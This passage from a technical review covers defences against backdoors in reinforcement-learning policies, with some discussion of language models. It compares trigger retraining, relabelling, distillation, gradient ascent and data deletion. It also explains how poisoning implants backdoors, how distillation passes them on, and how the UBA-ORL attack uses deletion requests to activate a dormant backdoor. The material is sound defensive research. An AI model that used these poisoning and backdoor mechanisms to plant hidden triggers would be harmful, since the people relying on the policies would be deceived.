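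The constraint still seems to work, on the evidence of experiments rather than the theorem. In Pong, raising ε from 0.01 to 0.05 cut SHINE's clean return from 0.734 to 0.333, while the triggered return barely moved, from 0.728 to 0.714. Yuan and colleagues describe the method as insensitive to small variations in this setting, which is hard to square with the clean figure. Lowering ε to 0.005 did no damage to either return. (According to Chen and colleagues in *Plan2Cleanse*, *BIRD* also regularises the network during fine-tuning.)

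### Results with the trigger present

Yuan and colleagues compared SHINE with direct retraining, which runs PPO in the same operating environment without a restored trigger or a constraint on clean states. They repeated each experiment with three random seeds and averaged the results over 1,000 rounds. The triggered returns below come from the operating environment, where the trigger appears at random rather than on every step. The StarCraft rows report battles fought by a team of agents trained with either the QMIX or the COMA algorithm.

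| Task | Before | Direct retraining | SHINE | Recovery, direct | Recovery, SHINE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | −0.010 | 0.032 | 0.728 | 6% | 107% |
| Breakout | 16.4 | 20.4 | 28.6 | 67% | 206% |
| Space Invaders | 108 | 639 | 833 | 92% | 126% |
| StarCraft (QMIX) | 19.6% | 82.6% | 99.1% | 79% | 99% |
| StarCraft (COMA) | 62.0% | 88.9% | 92.3% | 78% | 88% |
| You Shall Not Pass | 17.9% | 27.8% | 48.2% | 31% | 95% |
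| Sumo | 10.4% | 23.6% | 32.4% | 70% | 116% |
| Run to Goal (ants) | 16.2% | 37.6% | 52.4% | 60% | 101% |

SHINE performed best in every comparison, and in most tasks it recovered roughly all of the performance lost to the trigger. In Breakout it recovered 206 per cent of the loss, but the trigger had lowered the score by only 5.9 points, so the percentage makes the improvement look larger than it was.

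Direct retraining recovered at least 60 per cent in six of the eight tasks, but it failed in Pong. It also damaged clean play there, so part of the failure was a general loss of skill.

The slow start of trigger retraining may explain another part. The Pong attacker had trained the policy to take one wrong action, so the policy seldom took any other when the trigger appeared. Yuan and colleagues also tested an untargeted Pong backdoor, under which the policy still takes the right action fairly often. Direct retraining reached a triggered return of 0.412 against that backdoor, and SHINE reached 0.530. But they don't give the score before the repair, so this backdoor may have done less damage to begin with.

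To find out how much SHINE's retraining depends on the restored trigger, Yuan and colleagues also ran it with triggers restored by Neural Cleanse and FeatureRE, two methods built for image classifiers. They treated each action as a class. For each method below, the first column gives the overlap between the restored and true triggers, where 1 is a perfect match, and the second gives the recovery rate.

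| Task | Neural Cleanse, overlap | Recovery | FeatureRE, overlap | Recovery | SHINE, overlap | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 0.27 | −13% | 0.94 | 19% | 0.998 | 107% |
| Breakout | 0.30 | −83% | 0.96 | −18% | 0.997 | 206% |
| Space Invaders | 0.22 | 32% | 0.93 | 51% | 0.998 | 126% |

The StarCraft teams showed the same pattern. With COMA, both classifier methods lowered the win rate under the trigger from 62 per cent to less than 24 per cent. Neither method applies to the wrestling and running games, which have continuous actions.

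A third classifier method, STRIP, recovered 92 per cent in Pong, even though its overlap of 0.85 was lower than FeatureRE's. The overlap score is evidently a poor guide to whether a repair will work. Similarly, among SHINE's results for 12 Pong triggers of different shapes and sizes, a trigger restored with an overlap of 0.998 led to a return of 0.548, while one with an overlap of 0.959 led to 0.712. Success probably depends more on whether the restored trigger affects the policy as the true one does, which counting matching pixels doesn't measure.

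The restored trigger clearly matters. When Yuan and colleagues searched for it across all the states they had collected, without first picking out suspicious moments, the triggered return in Pong fell from 0.728 to 0.109. How the trigger helps is less clear. The printed algorithm uses it only to sort states for the clean constraint, and loosening that constraint hardly affected the triggered return. An appendix mentions that the retraining also masks out the suspected trigger, which could account for much of the benefit, but no experiment isolates that step.

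Two teams returned to SHINE in 2026. In *Plan2Cleanse*, Chen and colleagues report that they used the official SHINE code for Atari games and exchanged several emails with SHINE's first author, but couldn't reach the published performance. They left SHINE out of their comparison and gave no figures for their attempts.

*BehaviorGuard* (Yu et al.) appears to confirm the original results. Across 1,000 rounds of Pong, SHINE raised the return with the trigger present from 2.1 to 17.9, while direct retraining raised it to only 3.0. Before the repair, the return without the trigger was 16.9.

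But these figures match the original ones too closely to count as independent confirmation. The two papers share eight tasks and two methods, and in 12 of the 16 resulting pairs of recovery rates, the rates agree to within 0.3 of a percentage point. In Pong, both papers report 6 per cent for direct retraining and 107 for SHINE, and in You Shall Not Pass both report 31 and 95. With COMA, both report 78 and 88, even though the trigger lowered the win rate by 34 points in one paper and 59 in the other. Separately trained policies would hardly ever match this closely, so the failed replication in *Plan2Cleanse* deserves more weight than it would otherwise have.

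Yu and colleagues also tested SHINE against attacks that its own evaluation had not covered. They measured an average recovery rate across tasks of 107 per cent against ordinary attacks. The rate fell to 72 per cent when the attacker kept the poisoned rewards within limits, 88 per cent when the patch moved around the corners of the screen, and 84 per cent when the trigger was a sequence of actions by a team. They attribute the lower rates to poorer identification of the trigger.

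Finding the trigger also takes longer than retraining the policy. Yuan and colleagues needed 12 hours on one graphics processor to find it, and 5 hours to retrain.

### What an inexact trigger leaves behind

A linear model roughly illustrates how much of a backdoor survives retraining when the restored trigger is slightly wrong, but it does not predict how much would survive in a real network.

Let the true trigger be a pattern τ and the restored trigger a pattern r, both scaled to length 1. Their cosine similarity c is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they have nothing in common. Suppose the backdoor consists of weights −a × τ, so the true trigger lowers the score for the right action by a, and the restored trigger lowers it by only a × c.

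Retraining shows the policy r, so every gradient points along r and the weights become −a × τ + k × r for some number k. Suppose training continues until r no longer affects the score. This requires −a × c + k = 0, so k = a × c. The effect of the true trigger is now

−a + k × c = −a × (1 − c²)

A fraction 1 − c² of the original response remains, which is 0.19 at c = 0.9 and 0.64 at c = 0.6. A test with the restored trigger would show no response in either case.

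The share of the return that retraining recovers can be higher or lower than these fractions. In the one-state game, a is 6.8 and the clean score is 2.2. At c = 0.9, the true trigger still lowers the score by 1.3, so the policy moves up 71 per cent of the time and the recovery rate is 79 per cent. At c = 0.6, the trigger lowers the score by 4.4, and the policy moves up only 10 per cent of the time. Retraining here removes 36 per cent of the response but recovers 11 per cent of the return.

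Since the true reward favours moving up, training could continue past the point where r has no effect and make r raise the score, which would offset some of the true trigger's remaining effect. At c = 0.9, offsetting all of it would require the policy to move up 97 per cent of the time on screens with the restored trigger, which is feasible. At c = 0.6, it would require more than 99.99 per cent, where the gradient is almost zero. This approach also relies on up always being the right move, which is rarely true in a real game.

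Deep networks can do better or much worse than the linear formula predicts, because their neurons respond only above a threshold. For example, a neuron might measure how well the input matches the true trigger, subtract 0.5, and output the result, or zero if the result is negative. An outgoing weight of −13.6 gives the true trigger the same effect on the score as before, −6.8. A restored trigger with c = 0.4 doesn't activate the neuron, so retraining leaves the whole backdoor in place.

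With c = 0.6 the neuron's output is 0.1, and the outcome depends on which parameter training changes. If the outgoing weight falls to zero, the backdoor is gone, even though the restored trigger was a poor match. But the gradient on the threshold is 136 times as large as that on the outgoing weight, so if the incoming weights stay fixed, training will mostly raise the threshold. Once the threshold reaches 0.6, the restored trigger has no effect, but the true one still lowers the score by 5.4. This is 80 per cent of the original response, compared with 64 per cent in the linear model.

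Retraining may not remove a backdoor even when the trigger is restored perfectly. In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) retrained backdoored image classifiers for five passes through a dataset in which a tenth of the images carried the exact trigger and the correct label. For three of the four attacks they tested, the trigger's success rate fell to about chance. They then searched for other small changes to the image that push the network's internal activity in the same direction as the trigger had. Many of these alternative triggers still produced the attacker's label.

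Retraining on alternative triggers worked even less well. One network, trained on a standard set of small images called CIFAR-10, had learned its backdoor from a white square. After retraining on alternative triggers, it still gave the attacker's label for 97.7 per cent of images with those triggers. Abad and colleagues tailor each alternative trigger to a single image, so the network had no common pattern to unlearn. A defender's restored trigger is normally one pattern for all states, which should be easier to train away.

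Their results probably overstate how much of the backdoor remained. Small tailored changes can fool ordinary classifiers too, so some of the alternative triggers might have worked on a network that never had a backdoor. The comparison with clean networks doesn't rule this out, because it covers only the original triggers.

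## Teaching the correct actions by imitation

Trigger retraining starts slowly because a backdoored policy seldom tries the right action when the trigger is present. A defender who already knows the right action can substitute it for the backdoor's action in triggered situations and train the policy to copy it. This method, behavioural unlearning by relabelling, does not require the training data that implanted the backdoor.

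In the one-state game, the policy moves up on the patched screen with probability p, which starts at 1 per cent. Trigger retraining changes each weight by an average of 2p(1 − p), or about 0.02 at the start, and nearly all of that comes from the rare upward moves. Imitating the label "up" changes each weight by 1 − p, or 0.99 at the start. With the same step size, imitation raises p to 50 per cent in about a tenth of the updates that trigger retraining needs, and to 90 per cent in about a quarter. But if the label is wrong, the policy learns the wrong action just as fast, and there is no reward to correct it.

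### Penalising the wrong action

Gradient ascent also trains on recorded bad actions, but it doesn't need correct actions to replace them. Imitation lowers the loss −ln p, where p is now the probability of the recorded action. Gradient ascent raises this loss, which makes the recorded action less likely. *Trajectory Unlearning on LLM-based Agents* (2026) describes this as reversing the updates that taught the behaviour.

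The probability taken from the bad action goes to the other actions. Chapagain, Hamdi and Filali Boubrahimi (2026), in *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal*, work out how it is divided in a text classifier. Each step of ascent raises the score of every other option in proportion to that option's current probability, so the most likely alternative gains most, whether or not it is correct.

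Suppose the one-state game has a third action, staying still, which also misses the ball. On patched screens the backdoored policy moves down 98 per cent of the time, stays still 1.5 per cent and moves up 0.5 per cent. If ascent acts directly on the three scores until downward moves fall to 1 per cent, the policy stays still 98 per cent of the time and moves up only 0.7 per cent. The attack success rate falls sharply, but the policy still loses. Chapagain and colleagues call this trigger shifting. In a game with many states, it can happen even with only two actions, because the policy learns to avoid moving down whenever the patch is visible, including where down is the right move.

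Ascent is also hard to stop at the right moment. Each update lowers the bad action's score by an amount proportional to 1 minus its probability. That factor is 0.02 when the policy takes the bad action 98 per cent of the time and 0.99 when it takes it 1 per cent of the time, so the updates are largest after the backdoor has gone. With imitation, the updates shrink as the policy learns. *Label Smoothing Improves Gradient Ascent in LLM Unlearning* (2025) attributes the collapse of models under ascent to ascent's divergence, and proposes training on safe answers as well, which is a partial return to relabelling.

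*Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition* (2025) tested ascent on CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. One of the backdoors was triggered by a noise pattern blended over the image. Ascent with the true trigger cut its attack success rate from 99.7 per cent to 0.01 per cent, and accuracy on clean images fell by only 1.5 points. One or two passes through the data were enough, and further passes often caused sharp drops in clean accuracy. Ascent with a restored trigger left the attack success rate at 76.4 per cent.

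*Ascent Fails to Forget* (Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues, 2025) identifies another cause of damage. The examples to forget and the examples to keep are usually correlated, so making a model worse on the first makes it worse on the second. The paper shows that in logistic regression, which has the same form as the policy in the one-state game, combining ascent with ordinary training can leave a model further from the ideal one than it started.

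Robot policies lose much of their skill under gradient ascent. *VLA-Forget* (Ranjan and Polyzou, 2026) compared methods for removing unwanted behaviours from policies that act on images and instructions. The repair problem is similar to ours, although these behaviours were not planted backdoors. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed after unlearning. Negative preference optimisation is a gentler method that treats the bad action as a rejected choice.

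| Policy and benchmark | Gradient ascent | Negative preference optimisation | VLA-Forget |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-7B, Open X-Embodiment | 40 | 74 | 78 |
| OpenVLA-7B, PushT | 22 | 65 | 69 |
| pi0-fast, Open X-Embodiment | 38 | 72 | 75 |

In all three rows, ascent reduced unsafe behaviour at least as much as the other methods. But a low rate of unsafe behaviour is weak evidence of a good repair, because a robot that can no longer do much will also do little harm. VLA-Forget uses ascent too, but it also trains the policy to keep imitating the behaviour that should be preserved. When Ranjan and Polyzou removed this imitation training, task success in the first row fell from 78 to 64 per cent.

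### Searching for better actions

PolicyCleanse, which dates from 2022 and had a conference version in 2023, finds its labels by searching for actions that earn more reward. Guo and colleagues designed it for games between two players, in which the trigger is something the opponent does. The repair has four steps:

1. Play restored triggers against the backdoored policy, and record the states and actions of the games in which it fails. The detection stage supplies the restored triggers.
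2. Restart the simulator from a recorded state and search, using policy gradients, for the sequence of actions that earns the most discounted actual reward from there. Keep the first action of that sequence as the label for the recorded state, and repeat this for every action to be replaced.
3. Record benign games, which the policy plays without the trigger.
4. Train the policy on the corrected and benign games together by behaviour cloning, which means ordinary supervised learning of the action that goes with each state.

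This method and trigger retraining both use the actual reward. Trigger retraining uses it to update the policy's weights directly, whereas this method uses it only to select the labels for the final training. The search needs to restart from any recorded state, which is possible in a suitable simulator but not on a physical robot.

Guo and colleagues used 10,000 benign games for Run to Goal with ants and 100,000 for each of the other three games. They trained for 20 epochs at a learning rate of 0.01, and the repair took about two hours per agent with parallel computation. They compared their method with the clean fine-tuning from *BACKDOORL*, using the same number of samples, and report a win rate at least 3 per cent higher.

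That is a low bar, because clean fine-tuning had worked poorly in some of these games, and a method could do slightly better while leaving most of the backdoor in place. Guo and colleagues plot the repaired win rates without listing them, and they do not compare the results with trigger retraining, so it is unclear whether searching for labels is worth the extra work.

The test is fair because training used only restored triggers, while the final games used the true trigger. In several games, the restored triggers looked similar to the true one and reduced the policy's reward by a similar amount. The repair evidently carried over to the true trigger to some extent.

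Using more restored triggers did not always help. In Run to Goal with ants, the repaired policy got worse when Guo and colleagues used more than 1,000, while 1,500 were enough for the best results in the other games. This may be because too many corrected games leave too little ordinary play in the training data. If each restored trigger supplies one corrected game, 1,000 of them make up about a tenth of the ants' training data, whereas 1,500 make up only 1.5 per cent of the data in the other games.

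The quality of the restored triggers is another possible reason. In a plot of the opponents' actions, the ants' true trigger lay on the boundary between normal actions and restored triggers. Extra restored triggers may have taught the policy about situations that the true trigger doesn't produce. Varying the number of benign games while keeping the restored triggers fixed would help separate the two explanations.

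### Relabelling a five-step game

In an example game, a runner starts three squares from a finish line and has five steps to reach it. "Run" moves the runner forward one square if it is standing and does nothing if it is lying down. "Stand up" makes a runner who is lying down stand, and "lie down" puts the runner on the ground or keeps it there. Reaching the line ends the game with a reward of +1, and running out of time gives −1 on the fifth step. The discount factor is 0.9.

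The opponent has just performed the trigger, and the backdoored runner lies down for all five steps. The table gives the best discounted return available from each recorded state after each possible first action.

| Step | Recorded state | Run | Stand up | Lie down | New label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Standing, 5 steps left | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.66 | Run |
| 2 | Lying, 4 steps left | −0.73 | 0.73 | −0.73 | Stand up |
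| 3 | Lying, 3 steps left | −0.81 | −0.81 | −0.81 | None |
| 4 | Lying, 2 steps left | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.90 | None |
| 5 | Lying, 1 step left | −1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 | None |

At step 1, a runner that starts running at once wins on the third step, for a return of 0.9² = 0.81. At step 2, the runner still has just enough time to stand up and run three squares. From step 3 onwards, the game is lost whatever the runner does, so all actions earn the same return. If the defender keeps the recorded actions for those steps, the training data will include three more examples of lying down after the trigger. Dropping these examples would be safer. Games with rewards at every step, such as a small bonus for moving towards the line, have fewer such ties.

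The search keeps only the first action, but it has to improve the whole continuation. If the backdoored policy finished the game after the first step, it would lie down again and lose, so running first would look no better than lying down.

The relabelled game also lacks a state that the repaired policy can reach. A repaired runner that runs at step 1 will next be standing two squares from the line with the trigger still in its memory, whereas the runner in the recorded game stayed on the ground. The benign games include a runner standing two squares from the line, but without the trigger beforehand. The network may generalise from these two kinds of example to the missing state. A more careful defender would run the partly repaired policy, relabel the new states it reaches, and train again.

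### Copying the policy's own clean behaviour

The backdoored policy performs well when the trigger is absent, so it can supply the correct actions as training labels. *TMT*, from October 2026, uses this method on robot policies. It freezes one copy of the backdoored policy as the teacher and trains another copy, the student, to ignore the trigger.

To collect training data, the defender runs two copies of the same task, one with the trigger and one without. The teacher chooses its actions from the clean view, and both copies carry out those actions. This produces pairs of observations with the same history of actions. The student then learns to minimise the average of

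|student(clean) − teacher(clean)|² + |student(triggered) − teacher(clean)|²

where each term compares the actions chosen from the views in brackets. The first term preserves ordinary behaviour, and the second removes the response to the trigger. Because the robot keeps doing the task properly while the trigger is in view, the data also cover the states that a repaired policy will visit. This avoids the gap in the runner example.

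In the one-state game, an equivalent loss on the probability of moving up has a single solution. The first term requires w to stay at 2.2 and the second requires w + v to equal 2.2, so v, the weight on the trigger, must be zero. Without the first term, both weights would rise by the same amount, as in trigger retraining without a KL constraint, and half of the trigger's effect on the score would remain.

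*TMT* applied this repair to three backdoors in the OpenVLA-OFT policy, using ten long simulated tasks. BadVLA makes the robot fail when it sees a white patch. GoBA redirects it towards a goal the attacker chose when a particular box is in the scene. DropVLA opens the gripper when the image contains a red dot and the instruction contains the word "carefully". The table gives the percentage of episodes in which the robot completed its original task.

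| Attack | Clean, before | Triggered, before | Clean, after | Triggered, after | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadVLA | 94.0 | 0.0 | 91.8 | 92.2 | 98% |
| GoBA | 95.0 | 0.4 | 94.6 | 94.8 | 100% |
| DropVLA | 94.0 | 0.0 | 94.4 | 95.5 | 102% |

Triggered success rose to between 92.2 and 95.5 per cent, while clean success changed by at most 2.2 points. The student controlled the robot throughout these episodes, so the figures include the effects of any mistakes it made. Small differences between the figures mean little, because even 500 episodes would give a standard error of about 1.1 points at a success rate of 94 per cent.

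These are some of the best repair results for any policy, but the conditions were favourable because the training pairs contain the true trigger. The experiment doesn't test whether the repair works with a restored trigger. The paper's ten baselines are all methods for detecting backdoors, so it doesn't compare its repair with any other. It describes the repair results as preliminary.

Distillation, which trains one model (the student) to copy another, should have the same problem as trigger retraining if the restored trigger doesn't exactly match the true one. It stops changing the student once the restored trigger no longer affects the student's actions, even if the true trigger still does.

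Two studies of language models tried similar repairs with triggers that the defender had to identify. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models*, used almost the same loss on models that fill in many words of an answer at once. Their detector, UNMASK, picks out the suspicious word in a prompt that contains the trigger. They trained the student for 600 steps on 512 unlabelled prompts, each with and without that word. Across 12 groups of backdoored models, the mean attack success rate fell from 95 to 1 per cent, and the mean quality of clean answers, on a scale of 1 to 5, went from 3.57 to 3.56. Some groups lost more quality, including one whose score fell from 3.76 to 3.38.

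A trigger that is a single word in a prompt is easy to recover exactly, and UNMASK located it more than 99 per cent of the time. Chapagain and colleagues dealt with harder triggers, including unusual sentence structures. They estimated the triggers from suspicious training examples, then trained classifiers to give the same output with and without them. In 30 of 45 settings, this brought accuracy on triggered text closer to that of a model trained only on clean data than the best competing method did.

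But in the worst setting, the repaired model classified only 46.8 per cent of triggered texts correctly, compared with 78.5 per cent for the model trained on clean data. Chapagain and colleagues did not repeat the repair with the true triggers, so the failure could be due to either the estimated trigger or the repair method.

### Which source of labels to use

*TMT*'s repair assumes that the right action is the same with and without the trigger. This holds for a patch on a camera image and for a harmless object that stays out of the robot's way, but generally not for an opponent's behaviour. With an opponent, the clean and triggered games also diverge, so after a few steps the teacher's action may not suit the player's position in the triggered game. PolicyCleanse uses reward to search for labels, which is slower but doesn't depend on this assumption.

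If the defender also has a separate policy without a backdoor, Guo and colleagues suggest using it rather than the search to label the recorded states. But a defender who trusts that policy and finds it good enough could use it instead of repairing the backdoored one. It is more useful as a teacher when it is weaker overall but still acts correctly in the states where the backdoored policy fails.

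### When the teacher is wrong

A student that copies its teacher also copies the teacher's mistakes. In the one-state game, the teacher moves up on clean screens only 90 per cent of the time, and a student that copies it perfectly will do the same with and without the patch. Labels found by reward can do better, because the search always chooses up. PolicyCleanse still inherits some errors, because the backdoored policy plays its benign games.

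These errors can be serious even when the policy seems to play well in ordinary games. Guo and colleagues found that their backdoored humanoid sumo wrestlers often fell when the opponent moved in any unfamiliar way, including when the opponent was untrained. They suspect that the wrestlers had overfitted to normal opponents. A frozen copy of such a wrestler would give bad labels in many states without a trigger, and a repair that copied it faithfully would preserve the weakness.

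A worse error occurs if the "clean" view still contains the trigger. This can happen when the defender tries to clean real triggered images by covering the suspected patch, but covers the wrong part. The teacher then responds to the trigger, and its bad action becomes the label for both images.

Student language models can readily learn a backdoor in this way. In *Does On-Policy Distillation for Safety Pose Backdoor Risks?*, Luo, Qi and colleagues (2026) trained initially clean students to match backdoored teachers on text that the students themselves produced. With 3 per cent of the data poisoned, the attack's success rate in the student was as high as 70 per cent. *On-policy distillation as a Backdoor Propagation Channel* (2026) traces the transfer to a consistent difference between the teacher's answers with and without the trigger. *TMT*'s pairing gives the student the same label for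 both views, which removes this difference only if the teacher's view is clean.

A student can learn a backdoor even from a teacher that has none. In *How to Backdoor Image Knowledge Distillation*, Ma (2025) poisoned the data with manipulated images that a clean teacher mistook for the attacker's chosen class, and the student learned a backdoor from those labels. A defender relabelling observations to retrain a policy should therefore collect them in an environment they control, rather than use recordings from the policy's supplier.

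## Deleting the influence of poisoned training data

Data deletion, also called machine unlearning, removes the influence of particular training records, aiming for a policy that resembles one never trained on them. Behavioural unlearning instead removes a policy's response to a trigger, regardless of which data caused it. Most work on data deletion responds to privacy laws that let people demand the erasure of their data, but the same methods could in principle remove the influence of poisoned records.

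A method can achieve one of these two goals without the other. In the one-state game, behavioural unlearning drives v, the weight on the trigger feature, to zero. Deleting every patched record returns v to its starting value, where it would have stayed without those records. If that value is close to zero, both methods give nearly the same policy. But if someone deletes only clean records, or only some of the patched ones, the deletion can completely remove the influence of those records and the policy will still move down when the patch appears.

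### Exact and approximate deletion

Exact deletion means retraining from scratch without the unwanted records. SISA, a faster exact method, divides the data into shards, trains a separate model on each, and combines their outputs. A deletion then requires retraining only the models whose shards held the deleted records. This saves little computation when many records are poisoned. If 50 poisoned trajectories fall at random into 10 shards, the chance that a given shard contains none of them is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5 per cent. Approximate deletion adjusts the trained network directly, with the aim of getting close to the retrained policy using far less computation.

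Both kinds need a stored dataset, so they suit offline reinforcement learning. PPO normally collects fresh experience and discards it after a few updates, which leaves no records to delete.

Offline methods usually delete whole trajectories (complete episodes of states, actions and rewards). Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) write in *UBA-ORL* that this is because removing single steps would break the sequence, and because privacy rules treat an episode as the unit that a person can withdraw.

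The way offline algorithms learn explains why a broken sequence matters. Many of them estimate Q(s, a), the expected return after taking action a in state s and then following the policy. They train each estimate towards

reward + γ × Q(next state, next action)

where γ is the discount factor. An inflated reward late in an episode therefore also raises the estimates for earlier steps. If the defender cuts out one step, the step before it still depends on the value of a state for which there may be no other record.

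### How TrajDeleter works

Gong, Li and colleagues (2024), in *TrajDeleter*, developed an approximate method for offline policies. They count a trajectory as forgotten when the policy performs worse in the states it contains. The method has two stages:

1. **Forgetting**, for 8,000 steps. The policy changes so as to maximise (average Q in the remaining states) − λ × (average Q in the deleted states), where Q is the value of the action the policy now chooses. In the main tests λ is 1.
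2. **Convergence**, for 2,000 steps. Training brings the new policy's Q-values on the remaining records back towards those of the original policy, and updates the policy to match.

The convergence stage repairs damage from the forgetting stage. When 1 per cent of the data was deleted, skipping the convergence stage lowered the average return by 1,297 points in Hopper, where a retrained policy scores about 3,400, and by 509 points in Walker2D. In Half-Cheetah, skipping it raised the average return by 284 points, so the stage doesn't always help. Deletion took a little over 3 minutes per policy, compared with 199 to 223 minutes for retraining.

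To check the result, Gong and colleagues built an auditing tool, TrajAuditor. It fine-tunes several copies of the original policy on the full dataset and records their Q-values along each deleted trajectory. If the Q-values of the policy produced by unlearning differ enough from those of the copies, the trajectory counts as forgotten. By this test, TrajDeleter removed 92.7 per cent of the target trajectories in Hopper, 99.5 per cent in Half-Cheetah and 90.5 per cent in Walker2D. Simply continuing to train the original policy on the remaining data removed between 26 and 56 per cent.

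The audit is a weak test of whether the policy resembles a retrained one, because TrajDeleter's forgetting stage directly lowers the values that the audit compares. A policy with far too low values in the states of the deleted trajectories would pass. In Hopper with the TD3+BC algorithm, the audit still flagged 7 to 10 per cent of the deleted trajectories after exact retraining, but none after TrajDeleter.

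The definition of forgetting also suits backdoor repair poorly. TrajDeleter trains the policy towards low value in the deleted states, whereas a repair should fix poor performance in triggered states. This may still help, because the Q-function was trained on the attacker's inflated rewards and probably assigns a high value to the attacker's action. Lowering Q then pushes the policy away from that action, but towards whichever action has the lowest Q-value, which may not be the right one. Gradient ascent has the same weakness.

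### Tests of approximate deletion on poisoned data

In the one poisoning experiment in *TrajDeleter*, Gong and colleagues changed the recorded actions in 1 or 5 per cent of the trajectories, trained policies on the modified data, and then deleted the influence of the altered trajectories from those policies. The table gives average returns for the 5 per cent case.

| Task | Poisoned | After TrajDeleter | Retrained on unpoisoned data |
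|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2,059 | 3,421 | 3,357 |
| Half-Cheetah | 5,455 | 5,679 | 5,761 |
| Walker2D | 3,158 | 3,855 | 3,868 |

Deletion restored nearly all of the lost return in Hopper and Walker2D, and about three quarters in Half-Cheetah. But this poison has no trigger and lowers the ordinary return, so clean data can help correct it. The experiment also lacked a comparison with simply training further on the remaining records, which might have worked just as well.

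In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) tested eight approximate unlearning methods on an image classifier and on the language model GPT-2. They gave the methods every poisoned example and up to a tenth of the original training computation. One type of poison was designed to lower the image classifier's general accuracy, which was 69.6 per cent with 1,250 poisoned images. Further training on the clean images alone raised it to 86.7 per cent, close to the 89.2 per cent that retraining achieved.

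The same further training generally failed against poisons with a specific target, such as a trigger word that makes GPT-2 give the attacker's answer. None of the eight methods matched retraining across the attacks. Gradient ascent reduced the effect of targeted poison in the image classifier but not in GPT-2. Against the accuracy-lowering poison, it reduced the classifier's accuracy to chance. *MUBox* (2025), a set of tests for deletion methods, also found that their success against poisoned images depends heavily on the type and setting of the attack.

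Pawelczyk and colleagues propose two explanations. The first is that poisoned examples move a model further than the same number of ordinary examples do, so undoing their effect takes more updates than a small budget allows. The second is that they move it in directions that clean examples don't affect, as with the weight v in the one-state game. The supporting experiments used linear and logistic regression, where the effect of removing examples is easier to calculate. If the second explanation holds for deep networks, a deletion method has to train on the poisoned records. TrajDeleter and gradient ascent both do, so training on those records doesn't guarantee success.

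A standard privacy test uses a model's error on an example to infer whether the example was in the training data. Pawelczyk and colleagues also found that this test made most of the methods look successful when they were not, so a defender should measure the triggered return directly. *TrajDeleter* doesn't report triggered returns for a backdoored policy. *UBA-ORL* does measure them, but it deletes other records and leaves the backdoor records in place. Neither paper therefore tests how well approximate deletion removes a backdoor from a policy.

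### Every poisoned record has to go

Even exact deletion works only if the defender finds nearly all of the poisoned records. Suppose the dataset for the one-state game contains 100 patched screens, all labelled "down", and the policy learns by imitation. If the defender deletes 80 of them and retrains, the policy still learns from the other 20 to move down whenever it sees the patch, because no remaining record pairs the patch with a different action. Learning the backdoor takes longer with fewer examples, but enough training leads to the same behaviour.

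Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, manipulated 1 per cent of the training data for image classifiers. Retraining without 80 per cent of the manipulated images did not remove the harm. In a dataset of 50,000 images, that would leave 100 manipulated ones. Schoepf and Foster (2024), in *Potion*, likewise note that poisoned data left in the training set puts the trigger back into the retrained model.

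Backdooring a policy may take even less poisoned data. Kiourti and colleagues implanted their Atari backdoors by altering 0.025 per cent of training states. If an attacker had poisoned 1 per cent of a dataset, a defender would have to find and delete 97.5 per cent of the poisoned records to reach that level. The comparison is rough because the Atari policies learned by playing, not from a fixed dataset.

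Selective Synaptic Dampening, an approximate method, did better than retraining when much of the poisoned data had not been identified. It weakens the weights that matter much more to the flagged examples than to the rest of the data. Goel and colleagues used it to remove a backdoor after identifying only 10 per cent of the poisoned images, although accuracy on ordinary images fell noticeably. Schoepf and Foster developed a version that reduced the average accuracy loss from 5.68 to 1.41 per cent. The method can work with a sample of the poisoned images because they all share a trigger, so a few are enough to locate the weights that respond to it. It uses those images to remove the model's response to the trigger, which makes it closer to behavioural unlearning than to data deletion.

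These requirements largely restrict deletion to the organisation that trained the policy, which could search its records for a restored trigger. Deleting some clean trajectories by mistake is less serious than missing poisoned ones, since TrajDeleter removed 5 per cent of a dataset with little effect on returns.

### When deletion switches a backdoor on

Deleting the wrong records can make a policy more dangerous. In the *UBA-ORL* attack, from September 2026, an attacker contributes two kinds of trajectory to a shared dataset. Both contain the trigger and have equally high rewards, but the backdoor records pair the trigger with harmful actions and the masking records pair it with normal ones. While both are in the dataset, the masking records offset the backdoor records and weaken the trigger's effect. The attacker later asks for the masking records to be deleted, which removes this offset.

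An imitation learner in the one-state game shows the balance. If the patched screens include m masking records labelled "up" and b backdoor records labelled "down", the policy learns to move up on a share m ÷ (m + b) of patched screens. With nine masking records for every backdoor record, it moves up on 90 per cent of them, the same as on clean screens, so the patch appears harmless. Deleting all the masking records makes m zero, and the policy learns to always move down on patched screens. Deleting half of each kind would not change the policy, because the ratio would stay the same.

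This calculation gives only an intuition for the real attack. The algorithms that Wang and colleagues tested also use value estimates and limit how far the policy may depart from the data, so equal rewards don't ensure that the two signals cancel.

The attack was tested on Hopper and Walker2D, two tasks in the MuJoCo physics simulator, with three offline algorithms. After each policy was trained, the masking records were deleted from its training data and the policy was retrained from scratch (exact deletion). Returns were then measured over 100 episodes with the trigger present for up to 10 consecutive steps. As a control, further policies were trained and the same number of clean trajectories was deleted instead.

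In the table, arrows show returns before and after deletion of the masking records. The loss is the clean return minus the triggered return.

| Task and algorithm | Clean return | Triggered return | Loss before deletion | Loss, clean records deleted | Loss, masking records deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, TD3+BC | 3,646 → 3,637 | 3,473 → 2,703 | 173 | 244 | 934 |
| Hopper, BCQ | 3,443 → 3,595 | 2,780 → 1,969 | 663 | 405 | 1,626 |
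| Hopper, IQL | 3,600 → 2,825 | 2,664 → 1,715 | 936 | 787 | 1,110 |
| Walker2D, TD3+BC | 3,272 → 3,116 | 3,141 → 2,330 | 131 | 219 | 786 |
| Walker2D, BCQ | 1,716 → 2,654 | 1,822 → 1,777 | −106 | −303 | 877 |
| Walker2D, IQL | 1,712 → 1,438 | 1,494 → 974 | 218 | −154 | 464 |

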